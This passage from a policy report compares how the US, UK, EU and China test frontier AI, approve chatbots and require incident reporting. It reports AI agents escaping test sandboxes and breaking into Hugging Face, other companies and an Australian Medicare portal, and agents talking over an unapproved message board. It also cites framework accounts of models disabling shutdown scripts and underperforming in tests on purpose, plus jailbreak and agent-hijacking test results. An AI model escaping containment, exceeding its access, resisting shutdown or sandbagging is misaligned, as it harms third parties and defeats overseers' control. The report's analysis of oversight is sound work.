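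The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access through the developer's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Before any of this, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards, which could settle many cases without a formal demand.

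If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a comparable power.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so by early December it had been able to evaluate models under Article 92 for only four months. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used this power. The article doesn't require the office to announce an evaluation, and a dialogue could be under way without outsiders knowing.

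Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't create a routine test before release. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a frontier model, and a developer can launch one while the AI Office is still reviewing its documents. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the office a report on each model, but these reports mostly contain their own results or those of evaluators they hired.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
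|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Not without risking a fine |
| When does testing happen? | Mostly before release | Mostly before release | Mostly after release |
| Which dangers? | Hacking under the order; also biological and chemical weapons under CAISI's mission | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and weak safeguards | Any systemic risk |
| Must anyone publish the results? | No | No | No |
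| Must the developer fix what testers find? | No | No | Yes, if the Commission requires it |

### What voluntary access achieves

CAISI has carried out more than 40 voluntary evaluations, a substantial number for such a small office, without any new law. Developers have also allowed unusually deep access. A company that trusts the testers may switch off safeguards, explain how to get the best performance from the model and answer questions during the test. The Commission can demand access under Article 92, but it can't easily compel willing cooperation. A company that expects a fine at the end of an evaluation may have its lawyers answer every question.

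Voluntary programmes can also change quickly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that CAISI's partnership with the data company Scale AI produced in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models often answered even after recognising that a question could have a harmful use. Writing a test like this into a statute would take much longer, and the statute would soon be out of date.

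### Where it fails

Developers can refuse government testing. Those most likely to cooperate already test their models carefully, so the government may never examine models from the least careful developer. Pressure to take part can partly offset this problem. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once most companies join, and a company that stays out may look as if it has something to hide. That pressure is weaker when nobody has to disclose who took part. The firm also expects some foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to an American spy agency, and their own governments may object.

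The order's narrow scope also leaves a gap. CAISI can still test for chemical and biological dangers under its own agreements, but companies now deal with two sets of testers, and the NSA and the White House back one of them. If staff time is short, the smaller programme will probably get less of it.

Secrecy lets companies choose what the public hears. Mitchell reports that when the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but the public heard their verdict from the company they had tested, and a company with a bad result could keep quiet. By contrast, AP notes that American road safety officials crash cars into walls, share the results with the public and use them to set national standards.

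The most basic problem is that a developer doesn't have to act on the findings. Suppose CAISI's testers find on day 20 that a model can break into a well-defended network, and the developer plans to give it to partners on day 30. The testers can warn the company and tell their superiors. If the company goes ahead anyway, it won't have broken any promise under the order or any federal testing rule. Officials can then let the company proceed or use an emergency power that Congress wrote for another purpose.

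Compulsory access alone wouldn't solve this. A government that could test every model but not order changes would know more about the models, but would still rely on developers to make changes voluntarily. Its testers would also need enough time with each model to find what a determined attacker would find, and CAISI would struggle to do that for every developer on $10 million a year.

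## Model filing and content enforcement in China

A company in China needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. No American, British or EU authority requires such approval. Chinese officials base the decision largely on how the chatbot answers test questions about politics, discrimination and other sensitive subjects. Chinese policy papers also discuss models that deceive their testers or escape human control, but binding rules cover few of these risks.

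### How a public service gets approved

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 17 asks only for a security assessment and the filing of the provider's algorithm, but the CAC has built a fuller approval process around it. A company with its own model usually goes through these steps:

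1. The company tests its service against a national standard, or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes an assessment report.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province. Along with the report, it sends its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and puts questions of its own to the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for a final review.
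4. The CAC adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number, which the company has to display in the product.

Filing a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) often takes several months. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can go through a lighter registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services.

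In practice, filing works much like licensing, because a company that launches a service before the CAC accepts its application risks having the service taken down.

After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can also require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable right to question a developer.

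### What the national standard tests

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, and a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approved.

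TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued an earlier version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The organisations that drafted the final text included companies that have to pass the test, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud.

The standard divides 31 risks into five categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
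|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to someone's health |
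| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two categories needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. People and software check separate sets of answers.

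The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

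Some of the requirements apply before training. If more than 5% of a sample from a website or dataset is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must then filter everything it collects. At least 96% of the items must be clean in a manual check of at least 4,000, and at least 98% in a software check. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week.

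How strictly officials apply these requirements is uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that its more demanding parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### A model that passes

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot and its testers get these results:

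| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 930 clean (93%) |
| Harmful content, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 945 clean (94.5%) |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 9 refused (3%) |

The chatbot passes all four tests. The company chooses test questions that are likely to draw bad answers, so the 7% in the first row is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would get one.

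But the pass marks are averages across all the risks, so a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. If 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse are about terrorism, the minimum for that risk, a random draw of 300 would include about 12 of them. The model could answer all 12, refuse everything else and still score 96%. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank were about terrorism, a draw of 1,000 would include about 25, and failing them all would lower the model's score by only 2.5 percentage points. An official who read the answers would probably object, but the company would have met the standard's numerical requirements.

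### What the test leaves unmeasured

The same chatbot could have any of these abilities without losing a mark:

- breaking into computer networks without human help;
- giving useful help with a biological or chemical weapon to someone who has got past its refusals;
- recognising that it is being tested and hiding what it can do;
- resisting shutdown or copying itself to other computers;
- doing much of the work of building a more capable model.

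The review overlaps somewhat with dangerous-capability evaluations. A reviewer would probably mark down a chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions, since the 31 risks include promoting violence and a general category of content prohibited by law. But this shows only whether the model will answer. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses gets the same mark as a model that can't explain it.

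That difference matters most when a company publishes the model's parameters, because users can then train the model to stop refusing. The standard doesn't call for testing the model with its safeguards off, or with access to tools and a practice network.

It does require companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to guard against malicious inputs. But under the suggested assessment method, the assessor reviews the company's plans and records and doesn't have to test the model by attacking it, so a company with weak defences could still do well if its records are in order.

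### The Qinglang campaign of 2026

Filing would have little effect if unapproved services could stay online. The CAC runs yearly campaigns to clean up the Chinese internet, called "Qinglang" ("clear and bright"), and in April 2026 it started one aimed at AI. China.org.cn's *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) reports the results of the first phase. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives figures from September, when the authorities were pursuing the CAC's targets for the second phase.

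| | First phase, reported in July | Second phase, reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unregistered models, weak safety reviews and filters, data poisoning, missing or faulty AI labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Products and sites | Over 14,000 AI products removed | Action against over 2,400 websites and apps |
| Content removed | Over 6 million items | Over 5.61 million items |
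| Accounts | Over 26,000 blocked | Action against over 49,000 |

In the first phase, the CAC also took down more than 1,300 product listings and nine illegal open-source datasets. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data or sources to distort its answers. The CAC had planned for the second phase to also cover astroturfing, the use of many fake accounts to imitate public support.

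Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI services had registered and labelled their output. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known banned material, and DeepSeek added software to detect manipulated training data. By September, according to the CAC, the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they had already listed. The providers of Doubao (ByteDance), Qwen (Alibaba) and other chatbots had also tightened their review of training data and output.

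These figures come from the regulator and count what officials did. A higher number could mean that people broke the rules more often or that officials looked harder. The CAC did not estimate how much banned material remained online or how much lawful material it removed by mistake. The 14,000 "products" include AI agents as well as websites and apps, and some agents are little more than a chatbot character with a picture and a profile. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many serious AI developers were breaking the rules.

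The campaign shows that the CAC can get large companies to change their procedures within months. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026. At that scale, officials could not inspect every service themselves, but making app stores check for registration lets them reach thousands of developers through a handful of companies. However, the reported results don't cover models' ability to hack, help make weapons or evade control.

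### Severe risks in official policy

Chinese officials have written about these dangers since at least 2024. That September, TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It raised the possibility of a future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

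TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the state news agency's website. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as already present. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that AI agents pursuing a legitimate task may decide to launch cyberattacks, and that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

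However, TC260 defines AI risk very broadly. It lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as a risk inherent in AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, notes that threats to the state's ideology and the loss of cultural diversity appear alongside catastrophic risks. The commentary also describes five risk grades and controls for AI agents, such as giving each agent its own identity and requiring a person to approve dangerous operations. These controls are much closer to frontier safety than anything in the filing test.

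The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies against, as quoted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That may give it some force, since a company that needs the CAC's approval has reason to follow the CAC's advice. But neither the company nor the public can tell in advance which parts officials will insist on.

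In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an existing assessment system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Comments by Wang Zhiwei in the same report suggest that testing still has gaps. Wang, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to write the framework, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure how well safety guardrails work.

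The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI mostly directs the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or report the results. Regulators can use it as a basis for more detailed rules, but they would still have to write them.

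Those rules may come first for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* points out that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

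### What Chinese developers promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have people attack their models before release, and protect their data and infrastructure. A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, so the commitments are probably less independent of the government than similar promises in the West.

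The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish, by February 2025, a safety framework defining which risks would be intolerable, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

The most detailed Chinese framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety and governance group based in Beijing and Singapore. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and risks to society as a whole, and sets two kinds of threshold. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a "red line" means the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

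The laboratory tried out the approach on Chinese and foreign models in a technical report published the same month. Its researchers tested seven areas:

- **Hacking and autonomous AI research:** no model crossed a yellow line.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.
- **Persuasion:** most models crossed it.
- **Deception and self-replication:** most models stayed below it, but some reasoning models did not.
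- **Collusion between AI agents:** the researchers also examined whether groups of agents would work together to cause harm.

No model crossed a red line in any area. These results are evidence that Chinese researchers can run dangerous-capability evaluations, but they are out of date as a measure of risk, especially for hacking. The laboratory also develops models, so it has a stake in where the lines are set. No law requires a Chinese company to adopt the framework.

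DeepSeek published some of its own safety testing in a September 2025 paper in *Nature* about its R1 model. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when combined with the filters in DeepSeek's own service. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that others could weaken its protections by training it further. This was a fairly frank admission for a developer, but DeepSeek made it eight months after releasing the model, by which time anyone could have downloaded a copy.

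CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes an industry in which safety testing is getting harder, defences are still at an exploratory stage, and older management methods don't fit AI well.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

Foreign researchers have tested how well Chinese models refuse harmful requests, and the models mostly did poorly, though each tester had its own interests.

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco used an automated jailbreaking method to test DeepSeek R1 on 50 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and illegal goods. R1 complied with all 50, though with a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 93%. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of the requests, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, complied with 96%, so weak safeguards were not unique to China. Cisco sells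 software that protects AI systems from such attacks, so alarming results help its business.

CAISI published a larger study that September, comparing DeepSeek's models with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

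CAISI is part of a government that wants the world to buy American AI, and Lutnick used the study to warn against relying on foreign models, which is a reason to check its choice of tests and comparison models. But a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and Cisco's result and DeepSeek's own admission both support the finding. These tests involved 2025 models, so they don't show how well DeepSeek's latest ones resist attack.

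In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards. The Straits Times reports that in August the model bypassed one of UK AISI's sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems during testing. UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to promote American products, but it depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models. The incident doesn't show that Chinese models are unusually hard to contain, since American models have also escaped from test environments.

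### Does content control help with severe risks?

An optimist would argue that China is building a system it can later use against more serious dangers. Officials already have a list of public services, a routine for testing them before launch and the power to question providers about their training data. The Qinglang campaign showed that they can also get unregistered products taken down and make app stores enforce the rules. If the government decided to require hacking tests, it would know which companies to contact and could withhold approval from those that failed, whereas the United States would first have to pass a law.

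Recent policy gives this view some support. In two years, TC260 has moved from speculating about a distant loss of control to setting out specific controls for AI agents, and the compulsory standard now being prepared could bring some of those controls into law. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. China's senior foreign ministry official for AI says the government is also speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

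A sceptic would reply that political control comes first and uses up effort that companies could spend testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can attack a power grid. Companies have to update a list of 10,000 keywords every week and their test questions every month, and employ people to monitor output. The standard took effect a year after TC260 first warned about loss of control, but none of the 31 risks it lists covers it. The second phase of Qinglang was almost entirely about content.

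The jailbreak results are also evidence against the idea that content training makes a model safe more generally. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the public in China, so it has to go through filing, but simple attacks still worked on its models. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese service has extra filters that a downloaded model lacks. But those filters don't restrict people who run the model themselves, including anyone who wants to misuse it.

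Content rules create real work for Chinese developers, but it is harder to show that they take effort away from addressing severe risks. No Chinese developer has published how it divides its safety budget, and a company that no longer had to censor political content might spend the savings on making its models more capable. American companies also put a lot of work into preventing offensive or embarrassing content.

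The list of services, the power to refuse approval and the app store checks could be reused largely unchanged with a different test, but the test itself would need replacing. People who can spot a subversive answer don't necessarily know how to judge an attack on a computer network, and a bank of 2,000 questions can't show what an agent would do when using tools for several hours. Wang's complaint about the lack of professional testing suggests that the CAC doesn't yet have enough people who can do this work.

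China would need a new rule to regulate models that a company keeps to itself, because the Interim Measures exclude them. Chinese officials may know more about such models than the rules suggest, since they have close informal ties with the leading companies. They don't publish what they learn, so outsiders can't check how much they know.

The compulsory standard for agents will be a good test of the two views. If it requires developers to measure what an agent can do with its safeguards off before their own staff start using it, China will have turned part of its content system into oversight of frontier development. The sceptics will have the better case if the standard mostly adds labelling and logging requirements and bans on certain outputs.

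## Finding out about incidents

Testing before release and China's filing process both happen at planned times, so neither would alert a government if a model broke into someone else's computers while its developer was still testing it. In 2026, AI agents from several American companies did this. Governments and the public learned of it mostly from one victim and the companies themselves, because the reporting laws in force hardly covered such events.

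### What a reporting duty consists of

A duty to report incidents must specify what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts and ends, who receives the report, and what power the recipient has to follow up. A weakness in one of these can make the others useless. A 24-hour deadline achieves nothing if the definition excludes what happened, and little if the recipient can't ask questions about the report.

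The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with New York's amended RAISE Act, the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, and the cybersecurity incident measures that the CAC brought into force in November 2025.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage | Close to California's | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm to a network, its data or its services, above a set severity |
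| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns of the incident | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The network's operator discovers the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
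| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Usually the CAC's provincial office |
| Follow-up | The office reviews reports; the Attorney General can sue | The department and the Attorney General share enforcement | Formal questions, then an evaluation of the model | Officials can summon managers and order fixes |

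Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives New York's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the department can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. California's emergency office has a similar power, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict as the state's.

California's definition of an incident is the narrowest part of its law. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's parameters, or a loss of control over the model, only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The one clear provision for near misses covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

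The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state dropped that wording when it aligned its law with California's, so the law now covers fewer events than the original bill, though its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's.

The EU's definition is also based mainly on harm, but the Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for cyberattacks and for models that copy their own parameters out of a developer's systems. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Meta did not sign the Code, so it only has to meet the Act's deadline of "without undue delay".

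China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network. An ordinary company has to report if, for instance, an incident exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan. These measures give a developer no clear duty to report that its agent has attacked somebody else. The generative AI rules contain a separate duty, but it concerns illegal content.

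### The unauthorised-access cases

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had said anything publicly, and OpenAI acknowledged days later that its models were responsible, according to KQED.

California did not require OpenAI to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The provision on deceptive models comes closest to applying, because the agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived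 OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

European law is less clear. Some lawyers believe that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official said they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. If the official is right, OpenAI probably had to report the attack, but a court might disagree with that interpretation.

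Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured and gave the models internet access. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case. No account of these cases mentions the injuries or catastrophic damage that California's definition generally requires. In Europe, the dispute over models in testing also applies to these cases.

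Less public information is available on Meta and Google. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Meta disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, named Google DeepMind on 9 October among the developers whose agents had caused incidents. Neither account dates the events, so the delay cannot be calculated from them, and neither describes harm that would have triggered California's reporting duty. In Europe, a reporting duty would depend on how serious the breach was and whether it affected the EU market.

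There have been other incidents besides these. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, though OpenAI said the agents had not compromised either site.

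### The Medicare breach against the clock

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some data that was not public, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament, with all times in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

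1. On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m., the agent gets into the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
3. On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m., OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The message goes to an inbox for security tips from the public.
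4. On 11 September, at 2.12 p.m., the agency's staff find the email in a daily check. They confirm the weakness on 15 September.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, when it had known about the breach for at least 29 days. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

Suppose each developer's clock started on 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the breach:

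| Rule | Report due by | Would the duty have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and the agent broke into a government server rather than deceiving OpenAI |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | No, because the law was not yet in force; its definition would probably exclude the breach anyway |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful, because the model was still internal and the affected system was in Australia |
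| China, 4 hours | 11 September at the earliest, when the portal's operator saw the email | No, because the network was outside China |

OpenAI missed the first three dates by two to almost four weeks, but probably broke none of these rules. Australia had no reporting duty for AI incidents either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the breach broke no current law. Australian police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

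Widening the definitions would not have been enough to warn Services Australia. California's report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento and the EU's to Brussels. California's officials may pass reports to the US government, but the law does not require them to inform a foreign one. None of the four regimes lists the organisation that a model broke into as a recipient, which may be the most serious omission for a victim with an unpatched server.

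A shorter deadline would also not have reduced the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to search its own logs, and may even give it a reason not to. Counting from the breach itself would be unfair to a company that could not have known about it. It would be better to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing, and to count the deadline from when a competent developer should have noticed the breach.

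Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". California's law sensibly allows developers to report before they have all the facts. The initial report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later.

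### What brought the facts to light

Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack did more than any statute to expose the Australian breaches. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found them while reviewing past training incidents in response to that attack. The review, which goes back to November 2025, was costing over $500,000 a day by October. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, OpenAI might not have looked, and Services Australia would probably still not know. Kwon accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

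Victims are an unreliable source of information about incidents, though, because they may not notice them. The Hugging Face attack was relatively easy to notice, since the company works in technology and the attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The agent in the Medicare portal was far less conspicuous. Many of the organisations that OpenAI has notified may also have been unaware that anything had happened.

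Outside investigators made the public account much more detailed. In a report published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the Hugging Face attack. These details matter to a regulator because they suggest a larger failure of supervision than "a model escaped" conveys. But METR needed OpenAI's records for this work, and no reporting law gave it a right to them.

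European officials learned of some incidents from the companies and of others from the press. In late July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By November, Virkkunen was less satisfied, saying that the AI Office had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, a problem that a reporting duty alone cannot fix.

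### Protection for employees who report

None of the main cases appears to have become public through an employee, although a confidential report to a regulator would not be publicly known. Employees could still be the best source on incidents that a company has found but decided not to disclose.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to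 anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower coverage is much weaker. An engineer who notices a strange entry in an agent's logs may not count as a covered employee. Even a safety researcher would struggle to qualify for protection when disclosing the Medicare breach, because the company's failure to report it probably did not violate SB 53, and the breach was far too minor to count as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only if they have reason to believe that the company has broken a law. SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of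 protected disclosures.

MultiState notes that the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That law also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. As with California's law, an employee first has to work out whether the rules cover an internal model.

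### How authorities have used what they learned

The AI Office has made the clearest use of incident reports. On 29 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request must set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers. On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and said that investigations could follow, although some press reports call the Office's questions an investigation.

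California's emergency office has published nothing comparable. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted. The office's yearly summaries start in 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer filed a report in the law's first year.

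State officials have acted on the public disclosures instead. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published its recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, and he sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which rest on older, more general laws. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and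 says it has strengthened its safeguards.

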